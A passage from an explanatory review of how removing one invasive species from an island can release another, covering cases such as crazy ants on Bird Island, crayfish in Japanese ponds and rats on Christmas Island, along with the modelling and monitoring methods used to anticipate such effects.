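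Cats may also respond differently to fox baiting from place to place. Where rabbits are plentiful, cats and foxes can both live on them without competing much. Where dingoes are present, they may limit both cats and foxes. Baiting also varies in thoroughness, and a campaign that removes a third of the foxes may leave enough to hold the cats down. On the evidence so far, cats could increase after fox baiting but won't necessarily, so managers who bait foxes should count cats too.

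### Ants after rats

Bird Island, an 80-hectare island in the Seychelles, had no rats until 1967, when ship rats arrived in a load of palm leaves for thatching a new hotel. A team eradicated them in late 1995. Common noddies, a kind of tern, then began nesting successfully on the ground, and turtle doves became numerous for the first time in over 20 years.

According to Feare (1999), *Ants take over from rats on Bird Island, Seychelles*, staff first noticed yellow crazy ants, a tropical species that people have spread around the world, in 1991, in small numbers near the hotel kitchen. By 1997 the ants were overrunning a large part of the island, and in 1998 they covered about half of it. They killed land crabs and some tern chicks, and native skinks disappeared where the ants were common. Sooty terns abandoned about 1.5 hectares of their colony, enough space for 60,000 pairs. According to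 Nature Seychelles' *Crazy Ants strike again*, the ants later reached 90% of the island and almost destroyed its *mapou* forest by tending the scale insects that suck sap from the trees.

Feare proposed that rats had been eating the ants, their eggs and their larvae, and that the ants spread once the rats were gone. He called this speculation. The timing is suggestive, but he had not measured how many ants the rats ate.

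Hill, Holm and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of the introduced yellow crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes on Bird Island*, found that in 2000 the ants on Bird Island were at least 80 times as dense as on other islands in the central Seychelles, but the islands differ in much besides their rats. Gerlach (2004), in *Impact of the invasive crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes on Bird Island, Seychelles*, dated the ants' arrival to the 1980s and found them abundant only in deep shade, so the vegetation may matter as much as the rats did.

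The ants can also become a plague where rats are present. They were already a serious pest on Mahé, the main island of the Seychelles, which has rats, and they formed vast colonies on Christmas Island while black rats lived there. Many introduced ants stay scarce for years, then suddenly spread, often once they find a good supply of sap-sucking insects. The Bird Island surge could have been one of these delayed outbreaks that happened to follow the rat eradication. Even so, Feare's advice to look for other introduced animals and plants before removing a vertebrate costs little to follow, and the ants had been known on the island for four years.

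### Crayfish after bass

Japan's farm ponds contain two American invaders, largemouth bass and red swamp crayfish. Anglers spread the bass, and people first imported the crayfish as food for farmed bullfrogs. The bass eat native fish and crayfish, and the crayfish eat water plants. Removing the bass could therefore cause a trophic cascade like the one on Macquarie Island, with crayfish increasing and eating more plants, as rabbits did there.

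In Shishizuka pond, near Tokyo, crayfish increased dramatically after the bass declined, apparently because bass had been eating them, and the lotus beds then disappeared. Researchers tested the food web behind this explanation by measuring carbon and nitrogen isotopes, whose proportions in an animal's tissue reflect what it has eaten, in samples taken before the lotus vanished. These confirmed that crayfish ate water plants, including lotus, and that bass shorter than 10 centimetres ate crayfish. Bullfrogs did not appear to rely on crayfish, so they were unlikely to replace the bass in keeping crayfish numbers down.

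The isotopes show what each animal ate, but not whether bass ate enough crayfish to limit them. Evidence from a single pond also can't rule out another cause, such as a change in water level. But Maezono and Miyashita reported in 2004 that crayfish also increased, and water plants declined, after people deliberately removed exotic fish from other Japanese farm ponds. This makes coincidence less likely.

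Removing bass still benefits native fish. A study of 11 irrigation ponds in Iwate, in northern Japan, compared three with bass, three where people had eradicated bass, and five that bass had never reached. The variety of fish rose after eradication, and topminnows and gobies gradually recovered. If a pond also has crayfish, managers still have good reason to remove the bass, and reason to trap the crayfish at the same time.

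### Telling a release from a coincidence

The cases differ mostly in what researchers measured before the removal and in whether they had somewhere else to compare.

| Animal removed, and animal that may have increased | Count of the second animal | Comparison without the removal | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possums and rats, New Zealand forests | Yes | Several untreated sites | Few that would affect only treated sites |
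| Foxes and cats, Heirisson Prong | Yes | One untreated area | Local differences |
| Cats and rats, Little Barrier Island | Yes, with no clear rise | Low-altitude burrows only | Rats changed their behaviour, or conditions changed on the high slopes |
| Rats and ants, Bird Island | Area covered | Other islands, several years later | Delayed outbreak |
| Cats and mice, Marion Island | Yes | None | Warmer climate |

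Comparison with untreated sites is more useful than a long series of counts for working out why a species increased. Marion Island has decades of data on mice, but we can't use them to separate the effect of losing the cats from that of warming, because both affected the whole island. The forest experiment was much shorter but gives a firmer answer, because a warm year or a heavy seed crop would have raised rat numbers at the untreated sites too.

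Counting the released animal also prevents the common mistake of inferring that its numbers rose because its prey declined. Strong evidence shows that the number of petrel chicks fell on Little Barrier Island and that rats could cause such a fall, but an increase in rats is only inferred, because trapping found no clear rise. The number of chicks could also have fallen if each rat had become more dangerous to them. This distinction matters when applying the result to another island, because an increase in rats and a change in their behaviour may not occur under the same conditions.

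The speed of an increase can also help show whether a removal caused it, even without a comparison site. Mice can multiply several times over in a year, so a release should appear quickly and then level off. An increase that begins ten or twenty years after the removal must have another cause, even if the removal contributed. Timing is less useful for ants, since a few colonies can take years to spread across an island, and even less useful for cats, whose numbers in Australia rise and fall with those of rabbits.

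## How common are surprise effects?

Ecologists studied many of the cases above because something had visibly gone wrong, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common surprise effects are. People who argue about the risk also tend to mix up how often another species surges after a removal, how often native species end up worse off, and how often anyone checked. For example, an island can have more mice after a removal and still gain seabirds, and an island with no reported problem may be one that no ecologist revisited.

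### A meta-analysis of removing one invader

*Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* (Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one average. The researchers wanted to find out whether native species do better or worse when people remove one of two invasive vertebrates. Their search returned 403 papers, and they kept a paper only if it measured the effect on a native species both with two invaders present and with one of them removed. Eight papers qualified and supplied 128 observations, since each had measured several things.

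One paper might measure the weight of a fish and another the survival of a seedling, so Ballari and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, an effect size called Hedges' d:

```
d = J × (average with one invader − average with both) / s
```

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results typically differ from the average, and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that young salmon average 10 grams in streams with two invaders and 9.74 grams in streams with one, and that s is 2 grams. Ignoring J, d is −0.13. The minus sign means that the salmon did worse after the removal. The difference is small, since an average salmon from the streams with one invader would rank at about the 45th percentile in the streams with two.

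| Observations grouped by | Number | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders: fish | 93 | −0.13 ± 0.03 |
| Invaders: mammals | 19 | −0.25 ± 0.08 |
| Invaders: amphibians | 16 | −0.13 ± 0.13 |
| Removed invader: carnivore | 106 | −0.13 ± 0.03 |
| Removed invader: herbivore | 6 | −0.06 ± 0.15 |
| Removed invader: omnivore | 4 | −0.32 ± 0.10 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. No group had a positive average, and most were clearly negative.

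Ballari and colleagues suggest that the two invaders limit each other. They cite an earlier review of 45 studies, almost all aquatic, in which invasive animals together did less harm on average than their separate effects predicted. Even then, removing one invader can help native species. Suppose one invader alone kills 10 animals of a native species a year, another alone kills 6, and the two together kill 13 instead of 16. Removing the first still saves 7 animals a year. Removal would harm the native species only if the two together killed fewer than 6, or if the second invader multiplied once the first was gone.

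### Why the average gives no rate for islands

The average effect of −0.13 doesn't measure how often native species gained, and many of the 128 observations could have been gains. One of the paper's reviewers suggested going back to studies that lacked usable numbers and classing each effect as positive, neutral or negative. Counting the effects this way would have come closer to giving a rate, but the published paper doesn't include such a count.

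The sample also poorly represents the removals that conservationists carry out. About 83% of the observations pair two carnivores, and 73% concern invasive fish. Four of the eight studies come from Ontario and Florida and deal with salmon, tropical fish and tadpoles. Only 19 observations (15%) come from islands, apparently 16 from New Zealand forests and three from a study of an endangered plant and the introduced animals that eat it on Cabrera, a small Spanish island. None of the eight studies followed an island eradication. Island managers worry most about cats with rats and cats with rabbits, and the sample contains almost no data on either pair.

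Studies of feeding, growth and social rank in fish can show that two invaders hinder each other, but not that the second multiplies for years after the first has gone, as happens in a surprise effect. The result may also depend on the experimental design. If researchers replace the missing invader with extra animals of the other invader, they are comparing a mixed group with a single-species one, and a native species could do worse even if no release occurred.

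The observations are also not all independent. Each study supplied 16 on average, and some of these describe the same animals. Measuring both the weight and the length of a salmon, for example, does not provide two independent tests. In the extreme case, where all the observations in a study repeat one another, the sample size would be 8 instead of 128, and the margin of error would be four times as wide (the square root of 16). The effect for fish would then be −0.13 ± 0.12, barely distinguishable from zero, and the margin should be wider still because it is calculated from so few studies.

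PeerJ's public *Review History* (2016) for the paper records that both reviewers raised this point and that the editor called it serious criticism. Ballari and colleagues responded by repeating the analysis with one randomly chosen measurement for each pairing of a removed invader with a native species. The averages were similar, and the editor accepted the paper. The repeat avoids counting both weight and length from the same salmon, but it still counts several pairings tested in the same study under the same conditions.

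Ballari and colleagues say that their interpretation may hold only for pairs of carnivores and that more data is necessary. On that reading, the paper is decent evidence that invasive predators sharing the same prey can interfere with each other, but it provides almost no evidence of what usually happens when people remove one invasive species from an island.

### Gains and losses after island eradications

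Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016) provide much more relevant evidence in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*. They searched published papers and databases and interviewed experts about islands in eight countries, which together account for 82% of the world's eradications of invasive mammals. They counted the native animal populations that had gained or lost, with each species on each island counted as one population.

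| Outcome for native animals | Species | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | 236 | 596 |
| Harmed | 7 | 8 |

The gains came from 251 eradications on 181 islands, and the losses occurred on six islands. The eight harmed populations had not recovered 3 to 17 years after eradication, but Jones and colleagues expect four of them to recover fully with more time.

Comparing the 596 populations that benefited with the 8 that were harmed makes eradication look somewhat better than it was. People brought about 240 of the 596 to the island, or added animals to them, after the invaders had gone. Another 163 arrived by themselves. These are real benefits, but a population can only be harmed if it already lives on the island. The fair comparison is with the 192 resident populations that grew, which makes the harmed share 8 out of 200, or 4%.

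The eight populations also don't amount to eight surprise effects. Jones and colleagues looked for declines from causes such as poison, habitat change or loss of prey. Poison and loss of prey can both harm a population without a second invader. Macquarie's skuas, for example, lost prey when the rabbits were removed. Short-term deaths don't count as harm. On Hawadax Island in Alaska, 320 gulls died after eating poison bait or poisoned rats, but the gull population was soon far larger than before.

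The tally also leaves out some of the best-known damage. It excludes plants, so it would have counted Macquarie in 2006 as a success for the returning petrels and left out the slopes stripped of vegetation. It includes only 20 invertebrate species. Because it counts only native animals, it also omits invaders that multiply without measurably harming a native animal.

The results also depend on when species are surveyed. Four species benefited enough for the International Union for Conservation of Nature to move them to a lower category of extinction risk. Two of them, Cook's petrel and the island fox, are standard examples of what can go wrong when invaders interact. The foxes recovered after people removed the pigs, moved the golden eagles away and bred foxes in captivity. A survey of Little Barrier Island between the cat and rat eradications might have counted the petrel among the species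 harmed.

*Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* (Graham, Benkwitt and Jones), a more recent overview that draws on work up to 2023, calls harmful side effects "exceptions to the general rule". Jones also led the 2016 study, and the overview relies on its figures, so the two are not independent. The overview does add more exceptions, and one shows that the species that increases can be native. On Isla Isabel in Mexico, a native milk snake increased elevenfold after people removed cats and rats, and it now takes 40% of the booby hatchlings. On Palmyra, people have had to pull up more than a million coconut seedlings since the rats were removed.

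The global model in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* also suggests large benefits. It estimates that controlling or eradicating the relevant mammals could prevent 41% to 75% of predicted losses of threatened vertebrate populations on islands, although the benefit may be small on large, wet islands. That estimate is for managing whichever mammals matter, so it is weak evidence about the effects of removing only one of several.

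### How often the conditions exist

Removing one invasive species can release another only where another remains. Jones and colleagues looked at 134 islands that have highly threatened vertebrates and have had an eradication. Of the 120 islands where the remaining mammals were known, 49 (about two in five) still had between one and nine invasive species, which might increase. Most of the 49 had rodents.

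Many of the 200 resident populations live on islands with no invasive mammals left, which dilutes the 4% figure. If all eight harmed populations lived where invaders remained, and the gains were spread evenly, the harmed share on those islands would be about 9%. The two counts cover different sets of islands, so this is only a rough ceiling on the reported share. The real share could be higher if people missed more losses than gains.

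Most eradication programmes target a single species, according to *A global picture of biological invasion threat on islands* (Bellard and Rysman, 2017), which also shows how often threatened species face more than one invader. Removing feral cats alone would free 10 threatened vertebrates from all their invaders, and removing feral dogs alone would free six. Removing both would free 27, because another 11 species face both. These figures come from adding up known threats and leave out any predator release that might follow.

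### How often anyone checked

Reported success rates for eradications are high, about 88% worldwide according to Graham and colleagues, but they measure only whether the target species is gone, not whether other species, such as ants or weeds, spread afterward. *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands* (Weiss, Brescia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands and counted an attempt as a success if monitoring at least two years later found no rodents. The success rate was 90% in New Caledonia and Wallis and 56% in French Polynesia.

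Segal, Whitsed and Massaro (2021), in *Review of the reporting of ecological effects of rodent eradications*, identified successful rodent eradications on 66 Australian and 124 New Zealand islands between 1964 and 2016. They found published quantitative monitoring of the ecological effects for 10% of the Australian eradications and 19% of those in New Zealand, or roughly 30 of the 190. Reports of animals killed by accident were rarer, at 3% and 12%. The rate of reporting did not improve over the decades, even as awareness of the problem grew.

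Unpublished reports supply only some of the missing evidence. Shaw and Willacy (2021), in *Informing island eradications*, reviewed management plans and other documents for 78 Australian eradications and found no mention of monitoring for nearly half. Where managers did monitor, they mostly tracked the species they were trying to remove.

Evidence is also scarce for the benefits of eradication. Jones and colleagues expected eradications to have benefited 107 highly threatened species, based on where those species live, but had evidence of a benefit for only 21. They attribute the gap mainly to a lack of monitoring, though some of the other species may not have benefited.

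### Bias in both directions

Missing surveys would do little harm if they were missing at random. They aren't, and it is not obvious which way the published record leans. Let a be the chance that someone studies and reports an island where another species surged, and b the chance for an island where nothing unusual happened. Then

```
odds of a surge in the published record = true odds × a/b
```

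Suppose 10% of removals cause a surge in another species. Surges would appear in 31% of published cases if they made a removal four times as likely to be reported, but in 3% if they made it a quarter as likely. Nobody has measured how much surges change the chance of a report, so a count of published cases can't be corrected for this bias. The published figures for secondary invasion have the same weakness.

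The value of a is probably high for spectacular cases. The dispute over Macquarie's rabbits alone produced three papers, and researchers seldom write one about an uneventful island. Jones and colleagues searched for reports of neutral responses and found none, which they attribute to the "file drawer" problem, researchers' tendency to leave unremarkable results unpublished. They also point out that slow-breeding seabirds may take years to respond, so an early survey that finds no change is weak evidence that there was no effect.

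But less obvious surges are easy to miss, because the species that increases is often one that nobody planned to count, such as a mouse, an ant or a vine. An agency that has just announced a success also has little reason to look for it. Seabirds were the most common intended beneficiaries in the Australian plans, so any follow-up on wildlife was likely to focus on them, which made it more likely to find gains.

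Among resident populations of native birds, reported gains outnumber reported losses by 24 to one. Losses could be as common as gains only if ecologists were 24 times as likely to report a gain as a loss, which is hard to believe because island birds are among the best-monitored animals in the record. Lasting harm to native birds and other well-monitored vertebrates after island eradications is therefore probably uncommon. The record for plants and invertebrates is too thin to tell whether the same is true.

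No one knows, even roughly, how often another invader increases after one is removed. Shaw and Willacy list 17 Australian islands where people eradicated cats but left rodents, in the hope that someone will study them. Macquarie is one, although rabbits surged there rather than rodents. On Lord Howe Island, rats remained for 39 years after the cats were gone. According to the 2021 list, 13 of the 17 islands still had rodents. Trapping rodents on those islands, and on similar ones that still have cats, would show whether rodents are usually more abundant where cats have been removed. It would also include the islands where nothing dramatic happened, but it couldn't replace the missing counts from before the removals.

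## Can a surprise effect be foreseen?

Before most eradications, nobody records what the other invaders are doing. Surprise Island, in New Caledonia, is an exception, because researchers studied its food web for several years before anyone laid bait. On most islands, managers know much less about what eats what, and modellers have tried to compensate for the missing information.

### Fieldwork before the bait

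According to *Avoiding surprise effects on Surprise Island*, researchers first assessed the risk that removing the island's rats would release another species, then adapted the eradication to what they had found. The island is uninhabited and covers 24 hectares. Ship rats and house mice arrived by accident, either during guano mining in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries or during the installation of an automatic weather station in 1965.

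Between 2002 and 2005, researchers trapped rats, examined their stomachs and droppings, and measured isotopes in their tissue. Seabirds made up to 24% of the rats' diet. When the birds were not breeding, the rats switched to sea turtles, so a study confined to one season would have missed a threatened animal in their diet.

Mice were an obvious candidate for a surge if the team killed only the rats, because they were scarcer than the rats and ate some of the same food. The team therefore eradicated both species in 2005 and confirmed in 2006 that no rodents had survived.

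In *Recovery of insular seabird populations years after rodent eradication*, Philippe-Lesaffre, Thibault and colleagues compare seabird counts from ten years before the eradication to about 15 years after it. They report that nobody detected a release of introduced plants or invertebrates.

| Seabirds | Breeding pairs before 2005 | Breeding pairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Noddies (two species) | 400 in 1995 | 5,346 in 2021 |
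| Frigatebirds (two species) | 398 in 1996, 220 in 2005 | 1,586 in 2017 |
| Red-footed booby | Never above 2,883 | 4,698 in 2017, 5,548 in 2019, 3,256 in 2021 |
| Brown booby and masked booby | | No lasting increase |

The early figures were extrapolated from counts in strips across the island, while the recent ones are mostly complete counts. This change in method would not easily explain a thirteenfold increase in noddies. The researchers had no comparison island where rodents remained, although they found no clear link between the bird numbers and the weather or the productivity of the sea.

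Some of the gain probably came from other islands. Frigatebirds take at least seven years to mature, so their rise within four years of the eradication can't have come from better breeding. Philippe-Lesaffre and colleagues think the new birds moved in from atolls 20 to 60 kilometres away. If so, the species as a whole may have gained less than the count on Surprise Island suggests. Noddies are small enough for rats to take their eggs and young easily, and they can breed at three years old, so they probably gained from both immigration and better survival.

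Brown boobies nest on the ground in the open middle of the island, and shrubs have been encroaching on it. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect the loss of the rodents started it. If so, this is a mild side effect of the eradication, and only long monitoring could have found it.

The mouse surge that the team feared never had a chance to occur, so the counts can't show whether the forecast was right. The forecast was still reasonable, since mice increased after researchers reduced rats in the New Zealand forest experiment. Acting on it was also sensible, because the main downside if it was wrong was some unnecessary effort against mice, which were harmful invaders anyway.

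Few islands can be studied as thoroughly as Surprise Island, which is tiny and has a simple food web. Baker and Bode (2021), in *Recent advances of quantitative modeling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, point out that understanding how species interact usually takes decades of research, which is rarely feasible. If the invader is killing native animals, more will die while the research is done.

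### Working out the direction of change

Loop analysis, which the ecologist Richard Levins developed in the 1970s, needs much less information. It is a form of qualitative modelling that uses only the structure of a food web, meaning which species affect each other and whether each effect is harmful or helpful. It aims to predict whether a species will increase or decrease, but not by how much.

The method follows every route by which one species affects another and multiplies the signs along each route. Cats harm rabbits and rabbits harm tussock grass, so the route from cats to tussock is minus times minus, which is plus. This means that cats help tussock and removing them harms it. If this is the only route, the prediction is certain, however strong or weak each effect is. But the method does not predict the scale of the damage, which Macquarie's planners failed to foresee.

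With cats, rats and seabirds, the direct route from cats to seabirds is a minus and the route through rats is a plus. The signs conflict, so the answer depends on the strengths of the effects. Let C, R and B be the numbers of cats, rats and seabirds. When the populations are steady, the growth rate per animal is zero for both rats and seabirds:

```
rats:      r_R − s·R − a·C = 0
seabirds:  r_B − q·B − p·R − d·C = 0
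```

Here r_R and r_B are the intrinsic growth rates of rats and seabirds. The rats' self-limitation, s, is the amount by which each extra rat lowers the rats' growth rate, for example by eating their food, and q is the same for seabirds. The other three parameters are tolls, the amounts by which one predator lowers its prey's growth rate: a for cats on rats, p for rats on seabirds, and d for cats on seabirds.

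The first line gives R = (r_R − a·C)/s, so the island gains a/s rats for each cat that people remove. Those extra rats lower the seabirds' growth rate by p·a/s, while the loss of the cat raises it by d. Seabirds therefore gain from the removal only if

```
d > p·a/s
```

In words, the cats' direct toll on the seabirds must exceed the rats' toll on seabirds times the cats' toll on rats, divided by the rats' self-limitation. With invented numbers for two islands that differ only in how hard each rat is on the birds:

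| For each cat removed | Rat toll of 0.0004 | Rat toll of 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rats (0.020 / 0.001) | 20 | 20 |
| Seabirds' growth rate gains, from losing the cat | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Seabirds' growth rate loses, from the extra rats | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Net effect on seabirds | +0.002 | −0.002 |

If two islands each have ten cats, removing all the cats raises the seabirds' annual growth rate by two percentage points on one island and lowers it by two points on the other. The rat toll differs by only half between the islands, and few field studies could measure it precisely enough to tell them apart.

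The equations leave out the food that rats get from eating seabirds. Adding it makes the change in seabird numbers smaller, because fewer birds support fewer rats, but doesn't alter the condition. They also omit timing. Seabirds benefit as soon as the cats are gone, while rats need a year or so to multiply, so the first breeding season could look like a success on both islands.

### Macquarie's food web in a computer

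Working by hand becomes impractical as the web grows. If every species affected every other, there would be two routes from cats to seabirds in a web of three species, 16 in a web of five and 109,601 in a web of ten. Real webs have far fewer links, but the number of conflicting routes still grows quickly. Baker and Bode put the limit for loop analysis at fewer than five species.

For larger webs, a modeller can use a computer to try many possible strengths for the links. The usual procedure is to keep the signs fixed, draw a strength for each link at random, discard combinations in which the populations could not settle at steady levels, and calculate the effect of a removal in each of the rest. The modeller then counts how often each species increased or decreased.

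*Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (Raymond, McInnes and colleagues, 2011) combined many possible models in this way. Dana Bergstrom, a co-author, had led the 2009 study of the rabbit damage. The paper appeared online in February 2011, between the two baitings, so its forecasts came before the result.

The models strongly supported removing rabbits, rats and mice together. When only one or two of them were removed in the simulations, the island's native species generally still suffered. With all three gone, the models predicted that tall tussock would recover, along with both burrow-nesting and surface-nesting seabirds.

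They also warned that mice might survive the operation, partly because of their position in the food web. According to Pyper, in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, an Australian Antarctic Division article, mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios in which managers targeted all three species. Rats probably suppress mice on parts of the island, so killing the rats helps any mice that escape the bait. A second warning was that redpolls and starlings, introduced birds that had probably flown to Macquarie from New Zealand and Australia in the early 1900s, might increase without the three mammals and affect the island's larger invertebrates and plants.

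The tussock and the seabirds did recover, though most ecologists would have expected this without a model. Springer records that the mice did not survive. This one success doesn't refute the models' warning that failure is about as likely as success. But the warning may have been too pessimistic, because a release takes time. Mice that lose their competitors gradually can breed faster than poison kills them, as in the earlier competition model, but not if a bait drop reaches every mouse within weeks. The models represent the links between species but not how much bait fell or where.

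Managers could act on both warnings. They needed to pay as much attention to mice as to rats during the baiting and searches, and to count redpolls and starlings afterwards. Raymond and colleagues recommend using the approach to help draw up contingency plans, which seems the right use for it.

### What "80% of simulations" means

Ensemble ecosystem models use the same idea but with full equations for how populations grow. A modeller generates many plausible sets of growth rates and interaction strengths, keeps the sets that allow the known species to coexist, and simulates the removal with each. This gives a range of possible outcomes for every species. For example, seabirds might increase in 80% of simulations and decrease in 20%.

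An increase in seabirds in 80% of simulations probably doesn't mean that they have an 80% chance of increasing on the island, because the percentage depends on the range of values assumed for the rats' toll on them. In the worked case above, seabirds increase whenever that toll is below 0.0005. Suppose nobody knows the toll, but one expert thinks it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0006, with every value equally likely. Seabirds then increase in 80% of simulations. If another expert prefers a range of 0.0003 to 0.0008, they increase in only 40%, even though the island is the same.

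Baker and Bode note that ecologists disagree about whether to treat these percentages as probabilities, and that this matters because standard methods for weighing risks need real probabilities. A manager can still learn from an ensemble. If a species declines under almost every plausible set of numbers, the forecast doesn't depend much on the modeller's choices. An 80% result is weaker evidence than it sounds, and depends on how the modeller chose the ranges for those numbers.

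Field data can narrow the ranges. Requiring an ensemble to reproduce past counts of rats and birds on an island will eliminate many of its parameter sets, and the predictions of those that remain may agree more. But few islands have counts of several species over several years.

### How good are the forecasts?

Baker and Bode reviewed modelling for island eradications. They found it well developed for deciding which islands to clear, how to split money between killing and searching, and when to declare that the last animal is gone. But they concluded that ecologists can't yet reliably predict how removing one species will affect the others. They think it is probably impossible to measure the strengths of interactions between species accurately enough for a detailed ecosystem model to separate helpful removals from harmful ones. They don't consider ecosystem models ready to be a standard part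 of risk assessment for islands.

This verdict comes from modellers who build ensemble models themselves, so it is unlikely to reflect prejudice against the method. It concerns general reliability, and some predictions are much safer than others. The direction of change is fairly safe to predict where a food web has one strong route, such as cats to rabbits to plants, but unsafe where strong routes conflict, as with cats, rats and seabirds.

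However, a manager doesn't always need a forecast. Baker and Bode suggest asking whether present knowledge is enough to choose an action and, if not, which data would change the choice. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of such data the value of information, which is the probability that the data would change the decision multiplied by the improvement that the better decision would bring.

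On the island with ten cats and a rat toll somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.0006, removing the cats raises the seabirds' annual growth rate by an average of three percentage points. The removal does harm in one case out of five, lowering the rate by an average of one point in those cases. A perfect study would avoid that harm, for an average gain of a fifth of a point a year. If the study delays the removal by four years, the seabirds lose 12 points of growth, which would take 60 years to make up. On these numbers, the manager should remove the cats now.

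If the toll instead lies between 0.0003 and 0.0008, removing the cats now lowers the seabirds' growth rate by one point on average, so the manager should leave them alone unless a study shows that the toll is low. There is a two-in-five chance of that result, and removal would then raise the growth rate by two points on average, so the study is worth 0.8 points a year. The study also causes no delay, because without it nobody would remove the cats. Field study before removal is therefore most valuable where the present evidence favors leaving the invasive species alone, or where removal can't be reversed.

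### How many extra rats would be too many?

More recent work on Christmas Island avoids the hardest part of the forecast, which is how much rats would increase without cats. Feral cats eat black rats (another name for ship rats), and both prey on the red-tailed tropicbirds that nest on the island's coastal terraces. Nobody knows how large the increase would be, so *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* (2022) calculates how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of removing cats.

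This amounts to rearranging the condition from the worked case. Dividing both sides by the rats' toll on seabirds gives

```
a/s < d/p
```

The left side is the number of rats released by removing one cat, and the right side is the number of rats that do as much harm as one cat. On the invented island with the lower rat toll, those numbers are 20 and 25, so removing cats helps the seabirds. The Christmas Island model estimates only the right side in advance, so managers have to track the left side by counting rats.

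The researchers had little local data, so they started from how much food a cat or a rat needs each day and how much of it is likely to be tropicbird. Rats take eggs and hatchlings, while cats take hatchlings and adults, and losing an adult matters more than losing an egg. To put these losses on one scale, the model uses a ratio:

```
young hatched this season that survive to breed / adults lost during the season
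```

The population grows if the ratio is above 1 and declines if it is below. One cat was equivalent to 77 rats (95% interval 30 to 174), so the tropicbirds gain if rats increase by fewer than 77 for every cat removed.

The model also estimates that 1,607 rats would be enough to make the tropicbirds decline with no cats present, but the interval runs from 103 to 5,910. Over the island's 135 square kilometres, that is about 12 rats per square kilometre, which is very sparse for rats. Field surveys have found rats taking few tropicbird nests. The model therefore probably exaggerates the harm an average rat does, since most rats on the island never come near a tropicbird nest. If so, one cat does more harm than 77 rats, and removing cats is safer than the model suggests.

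### Triggers on Christmas Island

In *Act for the best, prepare for the worst*, Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden (2025) used a count of damaged nests instead of a count of rats to set a trigger, a level of damage fixed in advance at which rat control starts. Christmas Island's managers began controlling cats in 2010 and have aimed to eradicate them since 2017, but they don't consider eradicating the rats feasible because the island's crabs interfere with traps and bait. Local control can still reduce rats around a colony for a short time.

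The island has more than 1,500 breeding pairs of this kind of tropicbird, the largest population in the world. Willacy and colleagues compiled nest surveys going back to 1983 and used them to set the death rates in their model.

| | Before cat control | During cat control |
|---|---|---|
| Nests surveyed | 551 | 217 |
| Nests that failed, for any reason | 69% | 37% |
| Model input: young lost to cats | 39% | 1% |
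| Model input: young lost to rats | 5% | 3% |
| Model input: adults that die each year | 17% | 14% |

The surveys come from different years and had no comparison site where cats remained. Nest failure ranged from 34% to 93% before cat control and from 21% to 48% during it, so a good or bad season at sea could account for part of the difference. The losses attributed to cats are much better evidence than these overall rates. Researchers attributed the loss of 35% of nests in 2007 and 43% in 2009 to cats, and later surveys found almost no losses to cats.

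Willacy and colleagues then ran a population viability analysis, which simulates a population year by year, with births, deaths and bad years drawn at random around the measured rates. They ran each scenario 1,000 times over 100 years and counted the population as extinct when one sex had disappeared. To represent a release of rats after cat eradication, they raised the share of nests lost to rats in steps of ten percentage points.

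Once the cats are gone, the tropicbirds recover quickly if rats stay as harmful as they are now. But if rats destroy more than 40% of nests, the population declines by about 1% a year. If they destroy 70% or more, it dies out in 17 years.

The 40% figure fits the island's history. Other causes, such as parents abandoning the nest, already make about a third of nests fail, so a further 40% would bring total failure to almost three-quarters. That is slightly worse than the average before cat control, when, the researchers estimate, the island lost about 1,900 birds to cats over 30 years or more.

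The 17 years probably reflect the model's age limit for birds, which is also 17. If a third of nests fail for other reasons and rats take 70%, no young survive. With 14% of adults dying each year, about 260 of the 3,350 birds would still be alive after 17 years without that limit. The exact date of extinction is therefore not very reliable, but the conclusion that the colony would stop replacing itself is firm.

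A trigger based on nests is also better than one based on adult birds. A 1% decline means about 15 fewer pairs a year, and no survey could distinguish that from chance variation on an island with steep cliffs and dense forest. Adults that raise no young still return to breed, so a colony can look healthy for years after it has begun to fail. The share of nests lost to rats would show the problem within one season.

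Rat predation is currently far below the trigger. Rats destroyed none of the 39 nests observed in 2017 and 6% of the 48 observed in 2018. In the model's inputs, about 14% of nests failed from unknown causes, but even if rats destroyed all of those, the total would be about half the trigger. Willacy and colleagues found slightly more rat activity at nests since cat control began, but no evidence so far that rats were doing more harm. *Investigating the impact of black rats (Rattus rattus)*, a field study of the island's thrushes, tropicbirds and other birds, concluded that rat control was not currently a priority but that monitoring should continue as cats became scarcer.

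Managers should start rat control well before the measured loss reaches 40%, because the tropicbirds are already declining at that level. A survey of 48 nests also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when the true loss is 40%. If managers acted whenever such a survey showed losses above 25%, they would miss a true loss of 40% only about once in 40 surveys. If the true loss were 15%, they would raise a false alarm about as rarely. A false alarm leads only to one round of local rat control, so a low threshold makes sense.

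Identifying the predator is harder than counting failed nests, because rats, crabs and goshawks can all leave an empty nest. The surveys that could tell them apart used cameras. *Science for Saving Species*, a Threatened Species Recovery Hub factsheet about the project, describes the intended result as a monitoring protocol with triggers for when managers should add rat control.

A trigger is a good answer to Baker and Bode's pessimism because nobody has to predict whether rats will increase, but someone does have to have thought of rats. Christmas Island also has yellow crazy ants, wolf snakes, giant centipedes and an invasive vine that is overgrowing nesting habitat, and a trigger set on rat damage would not respond directly to any of them. The tropicbird was a convenient choice because ecologists had data on it and could monitor its nests. A forest bird that suffered more from rats could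 decline unnoticed while damage to tropicbird nests stayed below the limit, unless managers monitored that bird too.

The money and equipment for the response also have to be ready, which they were not when Macquarie's rabbits multiplied. Rats around a tropicbird colony can take every egg and chick in a season, so the bait stations and the people to fill them need a budget before the cats are gone.

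## In what order should several invaders be removed?

If managers must reserve money for rat control before they kill the last cat, they might do better to spend it on removing both species at once. Few agencies can afford that, so most have to choose which invader to target first. Two models from one group of Australian mathematicians lead to different recommendations because they represent different food webs.

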